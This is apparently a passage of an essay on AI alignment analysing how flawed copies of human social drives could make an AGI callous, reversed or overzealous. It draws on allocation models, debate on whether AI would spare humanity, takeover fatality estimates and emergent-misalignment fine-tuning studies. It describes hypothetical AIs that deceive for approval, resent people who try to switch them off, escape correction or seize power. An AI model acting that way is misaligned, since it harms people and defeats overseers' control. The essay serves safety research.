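| Drive too weak | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | −4 | −2 |
| Pain mistaken for mild discomfort | 1 | +1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
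| Zoe not recognised as a person | 0 | +1 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Zoe treated as an enemy | 1 | −1 | 1 | −4 | +4 |

Halving the arousal halves the discomfort. The weakened drive still responds to the right people in the right direction. This kind of error best fits the inference from human psychopathy, and a small error of this kind changes the reward only slightly.

Learning could still turn a small change into a larger one. Suppose that paying attention to other people brings an average reward of 2a, and that the agent could get 0.5 by thinking about something else. Attention to others is better by 1.5 when a = 1 and by 0.5 when a = 0.5, but it is worse by 0.1 when a = 0.2, so the agent gradually stops paying attention. After that, it gets hardly any social rewards and has little chance to relearn the habit. The habit therefore has a threshold at a = 0.25, even though a itself varies smoothly.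 Real situations differ in how rewarding they are, so an agent would probably lose the habit in some before others, which would make the overall decline less abrupt.

A drive can also be too strong. Byrnes compares another person's distress to litter in a park. Someone who finds a single piece may pick it up, but someone who finds a skip full will probably go and sit somewhere else. An agent that finds suffering overwhelming may likewise avoid people who suffer, which looks much like indifference. Programmers who turned Sympathy Reward up to guard against psychopathy could therefore make matters worse.

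Leaving out a drive is an abrupt error, since a line of code is either there or not. How much the omission changes the agent depends on what the drive did. Omitting a very weak reward would make little difference. Omitting the signal that marks someone as a person would set c to 0 for everyone, eliminating both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Injuries to the human brain have similarly uneven effects, as the cases of S.M. and B.W. show.

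Some omissions would produce characters that no human scale describes. If the programmers forgot the step that cuts off attention to one's own state, the agent would tend to mistake its own feelings for other people's. When it was content, it would think everyone around it was content too and see no reason to help. Such an agent could strongly want other people to be happy and still neglect them badly.

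Deliberately leaving out emotions carries a related risk. Byrnes thinks sympathy for victims would be reason enough for an AGI without spite to stand up to bullies. But the circuit recognises other people's feelings by briefly simulating them, so an agent that had never felt spite might be unable to recognise it in others. He suggests that programmers may have to include such emotions at very low levels, or only during training. Leaving out jealousy might also remove the desire for equality, because jealousy may come from the same innate reactions as the sense of fairness.

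Byrnes worries most about a copy that omits Approval Reward, because Approval Reward counterbalances sympathy. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel good regardless of what they wanted for themselves. It might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, or replace humanity with something that could feel more pleasure. Byrnes calls this "bliss-maxxing". He thinks ordinary people are slightly tempted to do similar things, such as slipping an antidepressant to an unhappy friend who has refused one. They resist largely because they respect other people's wishes and would be ashamed to ignore them, and he attributes both the respect and the shame to Approval Reward.

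An AGI with only Approval Reward would have the opposite problem. It would want admiration, and a powerful enough system could get it by deceiving people or altering their brains so that they adored it. Even a modestly capable system may learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people react to how it comes across.

Programmers could change the balance between the two rewards gradually, and Byrnes expects some range of strengths to work. In a person with low arousal, both rewards are weak, so the person is callous and cares little for approval. But at the extremes, a programmer could omit one reward and leave the other at full strength. The result would not be a weaker version of human concern, and it would be much further from the human pattern than a moderate reduction in both.

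### Drives that respond to the wrong beings or in the wrong direction

An AGI could have social drives of the right strength but apply them to the wrong beings. Byrnes calls this the problem of getting the right "moral circle". People's innate detectors respond reliably to family members and not at all to bacteria. In between, a lot depends on culture and experience, so some people care about bees and others regard them as little machines. Leaving people out of the circle is dehumanisation. The harm from wrongly including things is less obvious, but an AGI that worried about the welfare of teddy bears might spend resources on them that people needed.

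This error can be small on average but complete for the people it affects. Suppose an AGI's detectors failed to register 1 per cent of humanity as people, perhaps because of how they looked or spoke. Its average concern for humans would be only 1 per cent lower than intended, but it would have no sympathy for about 80 million people. A human rater who saw it interact only with the other 99 per cent would find nothing wrong.

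The boundary of the circle may also move. *Social drives 1* lists five ways sympathy can fail to arise. Someone may not be paying attention to the sufferer, may not see them as a person, may regard them as an enemy or as unimportant, or may think they are fine. Sympathy for someone in pain is unpleasant, so people have a motive to let one of these happen, most simply by looking away, and they sometimes talk themselves into it. Dehumanisation is therefore a risk even with a perfect copy of the human drive. Byrnes thinks people resist the temptation partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate, which is another reason for programmers to include Approval Reward.

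Byrnes leans towards deliberately making an AGI respond to people and not to animals, reasoning that it would still treat animals well if people wanted it to. The AGI would then respond to a narrower range of creatures than many humans do, since their detectors also respond to appealing animals.

A gosling's social drive can be strong and still attach permanently to the wrong object. Byrnes explains in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that goslings learn what their mother looks like between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follow her around. If she is missing, they may fix on another animal, a boot or a box. He suggests that an innate detector signals to the learning system what counts as a mother during those hours and then stops for good, so later experience can't correct the mistake.

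An AGI's programmers would face a similar choice about when to stop correcting it. Byrnes prefers to let the AGI learn about human emotions by observing people, for example in online videos, and then to find and label the concepts inside it that correspond to those emotions. If the label for happiness landed on a concept closer to smiling, the AGI would want people to smile. If the programmers keep updating such labels, changes in the world may eventually make them reward something nobody intended. If they stop, the labels may lose their original meaning as the AGI learns more. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable but thinks programmers would mostly have to keep updating the labels.

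The most alarming entry in the table is a reversed sign, which turns 4 units of discomfort at Zoe's pain into 4 units of pleasure. In software, a single misplaced minus sign could do this. The setting could also drift gradually across zero, from friend to stranger to enemy. The reward in the formula would then change smoothly, but Byrnes suspects that the brain does something more abrupt.

He compares the scale from friend to enemy to hunger. One group of neurons is active when an animal is hungry and another when it is full, and each inhibits the other. Hunger varies by degree, but the two groups also have different effects. The hunger neurons increase tolerance of pain, for example, while the fullness neurons increase sex drive. If the brain represents friends and enemies in the same way, then crossing from friend to enemy would bring in new reactions, such as anger and a desire to punish.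 A continuous quantity would then produce a difference in kind within one person. This might also fit the finding that people with more psychopathic traits take more pleasure in treating others callously, though a wish to relieve boredom could explain that too.

Programmers could prevent the reversal by fixing the setting at a positive value, which Byrnes calls easy and obvious. A faithful copy would lack this protection. In Byrnes's account, people tend to see someone as an enemy when that person makes their life worse. Even without any copying error, an AGI with this feature might come to see the people who restricted it or tried to switch it off as enemies, and enjoy their misfortunes.

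### The right drives with an alien upbringing

Byrnes argues that a good upbringing isn't enough without the right drives. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, sometimes with gruesome results, because the animals lacked the drives that make a human child respond to such a home. He also warns against assuming that upbringing hardly matters if the drives are right, citing feral children and a notorious Romanian orphanage, where children with ordinary human genes grew up in conditions far outside the normal range.

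Twin studies do not justify that mistake. The environment that twins share had little influence on callousness, but nearly all of those children grew up in ordinary homes, with people who talked to them, so the studies could not show what growing up without such a home would do. Byrnes himself doubts that a world of kindness and rewards would cure a psychopath, but his doubt also concerns people with human bodies in a human society.

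An AGI's childhood could be strange simply because it was fast. If the system ran at 1,000 times human speed, it could get 20 years of experience in about a week. Live conversations with people would then take up most of the training time, so the programmers would have a strong incentive to use recordings instead.

An AGI can learn sympathy from videos because it can see what happens to the people in them, but it can't learn much about approval that way because nobody in the videos is thinking about the AGI. A programmer who included both rewards but gave the AGI too little live contact with people might therefore produce something close to an AGI with Sympathy Reward alone. Even with correct code, the agent would lack approval as a counterweight to sympathy. Byrnes therefore wants the system to talk to real people as well. Its programmers could choose whose approval it cared about.

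An AGI would also eventually face different circumstances from ours. Approval Reward developed among people of roughly equal power, who could catch and shame one another. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, might know that nobody could catch it. If it was honest because it feared exposure, it could start lying once it became powerful enough, perhaps long after it had passed every test.

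Byrnes considers both sides of this worry at length. Against it, he notes that people also take pride in honesty for its own sake, and care how they would look to Jesus or even a cartoon character, though they don't expect either to catch them in a lie. He concludes that such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but not automatically. Human experience is little help here, because even dictators depend on other people and can lose their power.

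### Outside the human distribution

Byrnes doubts that anyone will reverse-engineer human social drives completely. He suggests that a more realistic hope is to understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry that produces 80 per cent of human social intuitions and behaviour. These figures are a rule of thumb, not an estimate, but they help in thinking about what an imperfect copy would be like.

An AI with 80 per cent of human social behaviour need not be 80 per cent as kind as a person. The circuitry it lacks probably has specific jobs. If human concern for others shows itself in ten kinds of situation, the AI would therefore be more likely to behave normally in eight and very strangely in two than to care somewhat less in all ten. Those two might be rare situations, such as dealing with a defeated enemy, which testers would be less likely to check.

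For this reason, Byrnes distinguishes two ways of arguing that an AGI with human-like drives is safe. If the AGI were within the range of human variation in every respect, we could look at how people behave and expect the same from it. If it is outside that range in any respect, we need a detailed understanding of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, which nobody has. He thinks an AGI will almost certainly be outside the range, because of its incomplete circuitry, its unusual upbringing and perhaps its intelligence. He sees no clear relationship between intelligence and kindness in people, and would hesitate to extrapolate one to machines even if he did.

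Anyone who infers from human psychopathy that a flawed copy of human social drives would produce a slightly callous AI is assuming that the AI would be like another human, a little further along the same scale. That is reasonable if the only error is a small reduction in all the social drives together, but not if the AGI has one drive and lacks another, or has the right drives towards most people and none towards the rest.

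The same point counts against calling such an AGI a psychopath. Readers of jessicata's *Moral Reality Check (a short story)* (2023) disagreed about whether its fictional AI, SimplexAI-m, was a sociopath. One thought it clearly was, because it followed strict moral rules but could only imitate empathy. Another replied that the boundary of sociopathy is useful for sorting people but makes little sense when extended to every possible kind of agent. Among humans, a lack of empathy tends to go with other traits, such as a willingness to break rules, so a single word can usefully cover them all. An artificial agent might have any combination of these traits.

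This objection applies whether psychopathy is a continuum or a category, because a faulty AI need not fall on the human continuum or belong to a distinct class of human psychopaths. For example, an AGI that put everyone on heroin drips because it cared intensely about how they felt would deserve a 0 for lack of empathy on the PCL-R, meaning that the trait is absent.

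## How weaker concern for others changes what an agent does

A weaker social drive affects other people only through the agent's choices. Those choices may not change gradually, even if the drive weakens gradually. Whether they do depends on what the agent gains by neglecting people, how badly those people need its help, and whether anyone can stop it.

### Dividing one unit of resources

Suppose an agent controls one unit of some resource, such as money or land. It keeps x for its own aims and leaves 1 − x to other people. Let w be the weight it gives to their welfare relative to those aims, so that w = 1 means equal weight and w = 0 means complete indifference.

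If each bit of the resource is worth as much as the last, the agent maximises

x + w(1 − x).

Suppose an agent divides a resource between itself and other people, and values each unit it keeps at 1 and each unit it gives away at w. It keeps everything if w is below 1 and gives everything away if w is above 1. An agent with w = 0.99 therefore leaves other people nothing, just as a wholly indifferent agent would, and a tiny increase in its concern for them can make it give everything away.

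Usually, though, a first meal is worth more than a tenth. A logarithm is a common way to represent such diminishing returns, because each doubling of the resource then adds the same amount of value. The agent now maximises

ln x + w·ln(1 − x).

The agent does best when it values a little more of the resource equally for itself and for others, at 1/x = w/(1 − x). Other people then get w/(1 + w) of the resource, which is 50 per cent at w = 1, 33 per cent at w = 0.5, 9 per cent at w = 0.1 and 1 per cent at w = 0.01. This agent fails by degrees, much as people in the social discounting studies gave up less and less.

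Many cases lie between these two. Economists often write the value of an amount m as m^(1−r)/(1 − r), where r is the rate at which returns diminish. Returns are constant at r = 0, and the logarithm is the limit as r approaches 1. The ratio of other people's share to the agent's own is then w^(1/r), which gives the following shares for other people.

| Weight w | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | Logarithm | r = 2 |
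|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 20% | 33% | 41% |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 1% | 9% | 24% |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 9% |

With r = 0.1, other people lose nearly all of their share as w falls from 0.9 to 0.5. With r = 2, an agent that gives others a hundredth of the weight it gives its own aims (w = 0.01) still leaves them 9 per cent.

Even a smooth decline in giving can have abrupt consequences. Suppose people need 5 per cent of a resource to survive. An agent with logarithmic payoffs leaves them enough only if w, the weight it gives to their payoff, is at least about 0.053. Halving w from 1 to 0.5 makes people poorer, but halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 leaves them with 4.8 per cent, which is too little to survive on.

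The weight w is also a ratio. Halving every reward an agent receives would not change its choices. But adding a strong new desire, such as a desire to solve mathematical problems, would lower w even if the programmers had copied the social drives perfectly. An AI could therefore act callously even if nothing were wrong with its sympathy.

Many choices are all or nothing, such as whether to stop for an injured stranger. An agent that gives others' welfare a weight of w relative to its own stops if w times the benefit to the stranger exceeds its own loss. Suppose it faces many such choices, with losses spread evenly between zero and the full size of the benefit. It helps in 60 per cent of them if w = 0.6 and in 50 per cent if w = 0.5. Over a lifetime of small decisions, then, a slightly lower w makes the agent help slightly less often, but in a single decision on which everything depends, it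 can change the choice from helping to not helping.

### Leaving something out of the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens when a goal gives no weight to something people value. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature has a minimum. The person builds a robot whose goal includes only some of the features, and the robot keeps changing the world until its score on that goal is as high as possible.

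If the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the robot's goal must be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could improve its score by reducing one of those features further and using the freed resources to raise a feature that the goal includes.

This might be harmless if the minimum were tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when it must be harmful. The robot will eventually push the person below any given level of well-being, however low, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. The proof assumes that the possible states at least that good form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, given some technical conditions. Diminishing returns protected people from the effects of a low weight, but they make an omission dangerous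 because the robot sacrifices things people badly need for things they already have plenty of.

Their example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and they value the sum of the four scores. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The best possible result is 5 for each, a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 6, a total of 18, and its goal includes only revenue and engagement quality. Shifting attention towards these two helps at first, and could bring the total to 20. But the system continues until these two are each at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, which lowers the total to 14.1, less than it was at the start.

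Giving a feature too little weight has a milder effect than leaving it out. If the goal included diversity and well-being at half their proper weight, the total would settle at 19.0, and at a tenth, 15.5. The theorem does not cover these cases, because the goal includes all four features.

The contrast is much greater when things can get worse without limit. For the agent with logarithmic payoffs, an observer who counts both sides equally would score the outcome as ln x + ln(1 − x). The score is −1.4 when w = 1, −1.5 when w = 0.5, −2.5 when w = 0.1, −4.6 when w = 0.01, and minus infinity when w = 0. An agent with a little concern stops taking from people at some point because it finds helping them more worthwhile as they become more desperate, while an agent with no concern has no reason to stop.

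A weak drive therefore differs in an important way from a missing one, but a small error can also do a lot of harm even when nothing is missing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either wait at an intermediate stage or go on to its real goal, after which it must spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the goal is worth 1,000 and each attempt takes 100 steps, pursuing it earns about 10 per step. If the reward function also mistakenly gives the agent 50 for each step at the intermediate stage, the agent will earn more by staying there forever. It will then never reach the goal again, even though the mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal.

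A social drive could go wrong in the same way. An AI usually needs people's trust before it can help them. If it also found being trusted slightly rewarding in itself, it might keep building their trust and never help them, because helping could put that trust at risk.

### How close an AI's values must be to ours

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, made the best-known argument that getting human values almost right can still be disastrous in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagined a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. In an example closer to sympathy, a mind that wants the feeling of having helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it actually helped anyone, might spend its existence enjoying an illusion.

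Yudkowsky thought that more than one omission would be this bad, but not all of them. He said that the full defence of his claim relied on most of his earlier essays, so the examples only illustrate the argument.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that these examples remove a value entirely and so imply little about smaller errors. A face without a nose doesn't look like a normal human face, but software that has learned from many photographs almost never leaves out the nose. Children make that kind of mistake when they draw from memory. Grace suggests that someone writing down human values from memory could similarly leave out boredom, while an AI trained on plenty of examples would probably make smaller mistakes. She adds that she cannot think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic.

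*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* partly answers that challenge, though in an artificial setting chosen to produce the effect. Grace's comparison is also less reassuring about a brain-like AGI than about an AI that learns its values from examples. The AGI might learn to recognise human emotions about as well as the software learned faces, but programmers would write its reward function themselves and could easily leave out something as basic as the nose is to a face.

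Grace also points out that human values are a region rather than a point, because people differ even after careful reflection. If an AI's values fell within that region, the future it created might be no worse, on average, than one created by some other person. But the region is very wide for concern about others. It includes people who give a kidney to a stranger and people who score 35 on the PCL-R, and few of us would want someone with that score to decide everyone's future.

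*On the fragility of values* takes a position between Yudkowsky's and Grace's. It holds that human values are fragile while someone is trying to define them but "reasonably robust" once fully spelled out. An AI that maximises the sum of a complete statement of human values and some unrelated goal will still benefit people whenever the benefit outweighs the loss to the unrelated goal. The unrelated goal does harm only where the two compete, though they might compete for nearly everything if the unrelated goal could use unlimited resources.

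According to a reply on the same page, people can get plenty of something that nobody is trying to maximise. The modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide, for example, although nobody wants it. An AI with no concern for human health might keep its human workers healthy because sick ones are less productive, but this would protect people only as long as the AI needed them.

### Whether a trace of kindness would be enough

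Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, have debated at length how weak an AI's concern for people could become before it let them all die. Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring that weaker beings get what they want. He thinks humans would collectively devote well over a millionth of their resources to this, and that an AI with far less kindness than that might still leave people alive.

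Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that an AI that had seized power and was expanding its industry across space would probably be delayed by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, if it spared people instead of killing everyone on Earth. The delay would probably lose it less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually use.

Even a weak concern for humanity's survival could lead an agent to spare people, without the diminishing returns assumed earlier. If the agent values that survival at a fraction w of everything else it could achieve, and securing it takes a fraction c of the resource, it spares people whenever w is greater than c. With c at one billionth, w = 0.00000001 would be enough. The earlier agent with constant returns gave people nothing even at w = 0.99 because each unit of the resource was worth more to it when used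 for its other goals. Here, a small share of the resource is enough to secure survival completely.

Christiano has several reasons to expect at least this much kindness. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we know, and they have it. An AI with many messy preferences has many chances for one of them to involve kindness. Small amounts of kindness also take so few resources that training would hardly select against them. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

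Soares's main objection is about what an AI would have to care about, more than how much. An AI might "satisfy people's preferences" by granting every wish, including the wishes of someone who wanted everyone dead. It might also do what people said they wanted when they were too young or foolish to know better. He doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks that if we met a young alien species, we would be more inclined to teach it about friendship than to grant its wishes. Christiano replied that ordinary people would try something else if they learned that the aliens hated this help. During the exchange, Soares became somewhat more willing to believe that an AI would keep people alive, though it might alter them to suit itself.

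Yudkowsky and Soares develop the objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, arguing that giving an AI some human values is not the same as giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI's preferences may also interfere with one another. For example, people who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might change us in ways it considered improvements.

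The disagreement is partly about which kind of copying error is likely. Christiano's argument works best for a drive that is weakened but still aimed at what people want for themselves. If weakening were the only error, even an AI far more callous than any psychopath might spare humanity. Soares's objection applies to a drive with the wrong aim. Making such a drive stronger would not help, since the AGI that put people on heroin drips would have a very high w.

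Redwood Research also lists cases in which a small, correctly aimed motive would fail. Competition between AIs might rule out any delay, or an AI might never act on such a minor priority. An AI might also be impatient. If it valued everything it could achieve 1 per cent less for each month of delay, it would accept a month's delay only if w exceeded 0.01, which is ten million times the earlier threshold of one billionth. A small amount of kindness would also probably not stop an AI from killing people to gain power.

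Redwood Research guesses that an AI that has taken over is about 85 per cent likely to have a small motive to spare people, and that this motive would be insufficient to protect them from the AI's industrial expansion about 20 per cent of the time. This gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is sufficient. After including other causes of death, Redwood estimates that about half of all people would die and that extinction is about 25 per cent likely. It presents these figures as speculative, and a commenter on the page put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

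### A workable range of sympathy

Too much sympathy can be as dangerous as too little, so Byrnes asks in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* whether any strength of sympathy would be right. He answers with a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist.

The pessimist fears that even if Approval Reward made the AGI respect social norms, sympathy would have more influence in the long run. The AGI might obey every norm while slowly changing them, until people accepted a future of uniform bliss that they would once have rejected. The optimist replies that human culture drifts partly because nobody is in charge of it, whereas an AGI with foresight would notice this pattern and could object to it.

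The optimist then argues that because arbitrarily strong Sympathy Reward leads to ruthless pursuit of bliss and arbitrarily weak Sympathy Reward does nothing, some strengths in between should matter without overriding everything else. The pessimist accepts this but says the argument is less than airtight, and adds that it is little use without knowing the right strength. Byrnes concludes that the problem is not impossible in principle, but that programmers could still fail to solve it in practice.

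The argument has a gap, because bad results at both extremes of sympathy do not guarantee a good result in the middle. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AGI neglects people when the strength of its sympathy is below 2 and overrides their wishes when it is above 5. Any strength from 2 to 5 then works. But if it neglects people below 5 and overrides their wishes above 2, no strength works. At a strength of 3 or 4 it does both, so it might ignore lonely people, who are easy to overlook, and drug sick people against their will.

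Diminishing returns also affect whether behavior changes gradually. If an AGI weighed bliss against respect for people's wishes, and each had constant returns, it would pursue only one of them until a small change in their relative strength made it switch entirely to the other. A programmer who adjusted the strengths gradually would never get an AGI that pursued a mixture of the two.

Human beings are the best evidence that a mixture is possible, since most people have some sympathy and would not force anyone into a life of artificial pleasure. Byrnes tentatively expects that an AGI could similarly care enough about the future to give useful advice, but not so much that it escapes control to shape it, because some people seem to have found that balance. However, the pessimist in the dialogue suspects that even humanity may drift towards bliss in the long run, and nobody has seen how people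 would behave with an AGI's power.

### Concern without checks

Most people with little concern for others still cannot treat them however they like. Grace notes that even particularly evil people usually behave acceptably because it is in their interest. Incentives can therefore make up for much of the missing concern, though she expects them to work less well on more capable agents.

The allocation model can show why. Suppose the agent can take at most a share c of all resources, because other people can defend the rest. With logarithmic payoffs and no other motives, it takes what it wants up to that limit. Other people get the larger of what it cannot take and what it chooses to leave them.

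| Largest share the agent can take | w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.01 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 33% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 33% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 100% | 33% | 9% | 1% | 0% |

An agent's level of concern makes no difference to what others get when it can take only half. If it can take everything, people depend entirely on its concern, and all but the two most caring agents leave them less than the 5 per cent they need to survive. Limited power does reduce the difference that concern makes, but the table exaggerates this effect, because real people with limited power still differ in how they treat others. The human studies mostly compared people with limited power, as in the top row, so they could not show how much damage the same differences in concern would do in the bottom row.

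There are few human examples. The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for about 30 years and, in the optimist's view, remained fairly sane and humble. But Lee did not have absolute power, and one successful leader is weak evidence of what usually happens.

Strongly diminishing returns might also restrain a powerful AI by making it cautious. In a discussion below Byrnes's article, a commenter defended a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley to build risk-averse AIs. Suppose an AI can receive 100 units for cooperating or try to seize 10,000. The attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the AI gets nothing if it fails. If it values every unit equally, the attempt is worth 5,000 and cooperation only 100. If it values an amount m at ln(1 + m), cooperation is worth 4.62 and the attempt 4.61, so it slightly prefers to cooperate.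 An AI with no concern for people might therefore leave them in control.

Byrnes was not convinced, because an AI that valued a sure payment so highly might also give its employers advice that pleased them but would not work, since honest advice might lose it the payment. The calculation also depends on rebellion being risky. If the chance of success rose from 50 to 51 per cent, the attempt would be worth 4.70 and the AI would rebel.

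Human supervision can correct a flawed goal before it does much damage, but this also depends on how powerful the agent is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model by letting a person change the robot's goal, or switch it off, at regular intervals. If the robot doesn't waste resources, the person can keep improving the world by changing its goal to whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't prevent these revisions. If the robot might waste resources, the only way to guarantee that it does no harm is to switch it off immediately.

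A somewhat callous person makes many small decisions, and other people can object to one before the person makes the next. An AI powerful enough to escape correction might need to make only one decision: whether to let people keep control. In that decision, a slight shortfall in concern for others could matter as much as a complete lack of it.

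## Gradual and sudden changes of character in trained language models

Nobody can test these ideas on a brain-like AGI, because none exists. Language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, are the artificial agents whose character researchers have deliberately changed and measured. They are a poor stand-in because they have no copy of human social drives. They learn to predict text that people have written, and further training turns them into helpful assistants. Their failures therefore can't confirm or refute a claim about what a flawed copy would do, but they are evidence about a more general assumption behind it, that a small error in making an agent produces a small change in its character.

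### Malicious answers after narrow training

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of these expressed a wish to kill people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Giving flawed code to someone who had not asked for it seems to have been what mattered, since the second control suggests that the code alone was not the cause.

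Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of malicious answers was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. A rate of 20 per cent could come from a model that is always somewhat malicious, or from one that behaves like a thoroughly malicious character one time in five. The same ambiguity arises with Mealey's two populations of cheats, one in which a few people always cheat and one in which everyone cheats occasionally.

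Some of the answers look more like reversed concern for others than weakened concern. Schreiber and Goldstein asked models to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, it described making the person beg for their life at gunpoint and then shooting them. Someone with weakened concern might shrug off a friend's distress, but this answer is closer to the reversed sign in the example of Zoe's fall.

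Training on incorrect advice can trigger the same change as training on bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect advice made the model broadly malicious. For example, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank. The matching sets of correct advice did not have this effect.

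To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. The feature with the most control over the malicious answers is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". They propose that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning that rewards bad car advice would then strengthen a malicious character, because doing so makes such advice more likely, and the character's other habits would become more likely too.

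*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features in four other models back to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Writers tend to make a villain cruel, deceitful and ambitious all at once, so fictional villains may be a distinct type even if real psychopaths are not. A model could then take on all of these traits together. This kind of sudden change depends on the model having already learned such a character, which a weak social drive would not supply by itself.

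The effect is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and scored their answers to 240 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were reliably worse after the insecure code, by 3.1 and 4.4 points in DeepSeek's two runs and by 1.0 and 1.2 in Qwen's. Three other models were worse in only one run. Larger models were generally more susceptible, and the two reliably affected models each had more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

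Size cannot be a strict requirement, though. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on harmful medical, financial and sporting advice instead of code. Wang and colleagues report that a model with only 14 billion parameters in that study gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining 99 per cent coherent. The training data probably explain much of the difference. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in two common model families, insecure code has this effect only on versions specialised for programming.

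*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), a benchmark, compared eight open models across several training sets. The models' susceptibility covered almost the whole range of the measure, and one recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed (an average shift of 0.001). Every model became less coherent, so part of the apparent change of character in some of them may be a loss of ability.

### How abrupt the change is

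Turner and colleagues also reported that the change comes suddenly during training. They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that in the simplest version pushes the model's activity in a single direction. Partway through training, that direction turned sharply, which they interpreted as a transition between an aligned and a misaligned state.

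Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this with the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B and thousands of pairs of risky and safe answers to financial questions. They trained it on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. To detect a turn, they compared the adapter's position at each step with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. A sharp turn appeared at about step 200 of the first phase and did not recur in the later phases. Across the experiments, such turns did not reliably coincide with changes in the model's answers.

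A second abrupt change in the same study was largely an artefact of answer length. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the model's bad behaviour, and further training on risky advice then had no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice could make the model behave badly again.

The usual way of counting can also make a steady change look sudden. In these studies another language model acts as judge and scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 and is still coherent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, and that the average falls in equal steps:

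- average 75: 0.1 per cent of answers score below 30
- average 60: 2 per cent
- average 45: 16 per cent
- average 30: 50 per cent

The first 15-point drop barely changes the count, while the last adds 34 percentage points. Rao and colleagues mention a similar earlier argument about abilities that seemed to emerge abruptly as models grew.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results are less open to this objection, because they compared average scores. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference between the insecure and secure versions stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew quickly. By step 8 the model had learned 93 per cent of what it would learn about writing insecure code. In other runs, the last harmless checkpoint came between step 8 and step 36. They saved only about eight checkpoints in each run, too few to tell a jump from a steep slope. Still, the delay shows that a model could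 learn nearly all of its narrow task with no measurable change in its wider conduct, and that a little more of the same training could then change that conduct a great deal.

### Turning a trait up by degrees

Researchers can also change a model's character without retraining it. Chen and colleagues (2025), in "Persona Vectors", start from a description of a trait in ordinary words. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the persona vector is the difference between the model's average internal activity when it shows the trait and when it does not:

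v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

Adding a multiple α of this vector v while the model is writing changes its activity from h to h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait, more so as α increases, and a negative α suppresses it. This adjustment is the closest equivalent in a language model to Byrnes's dials.

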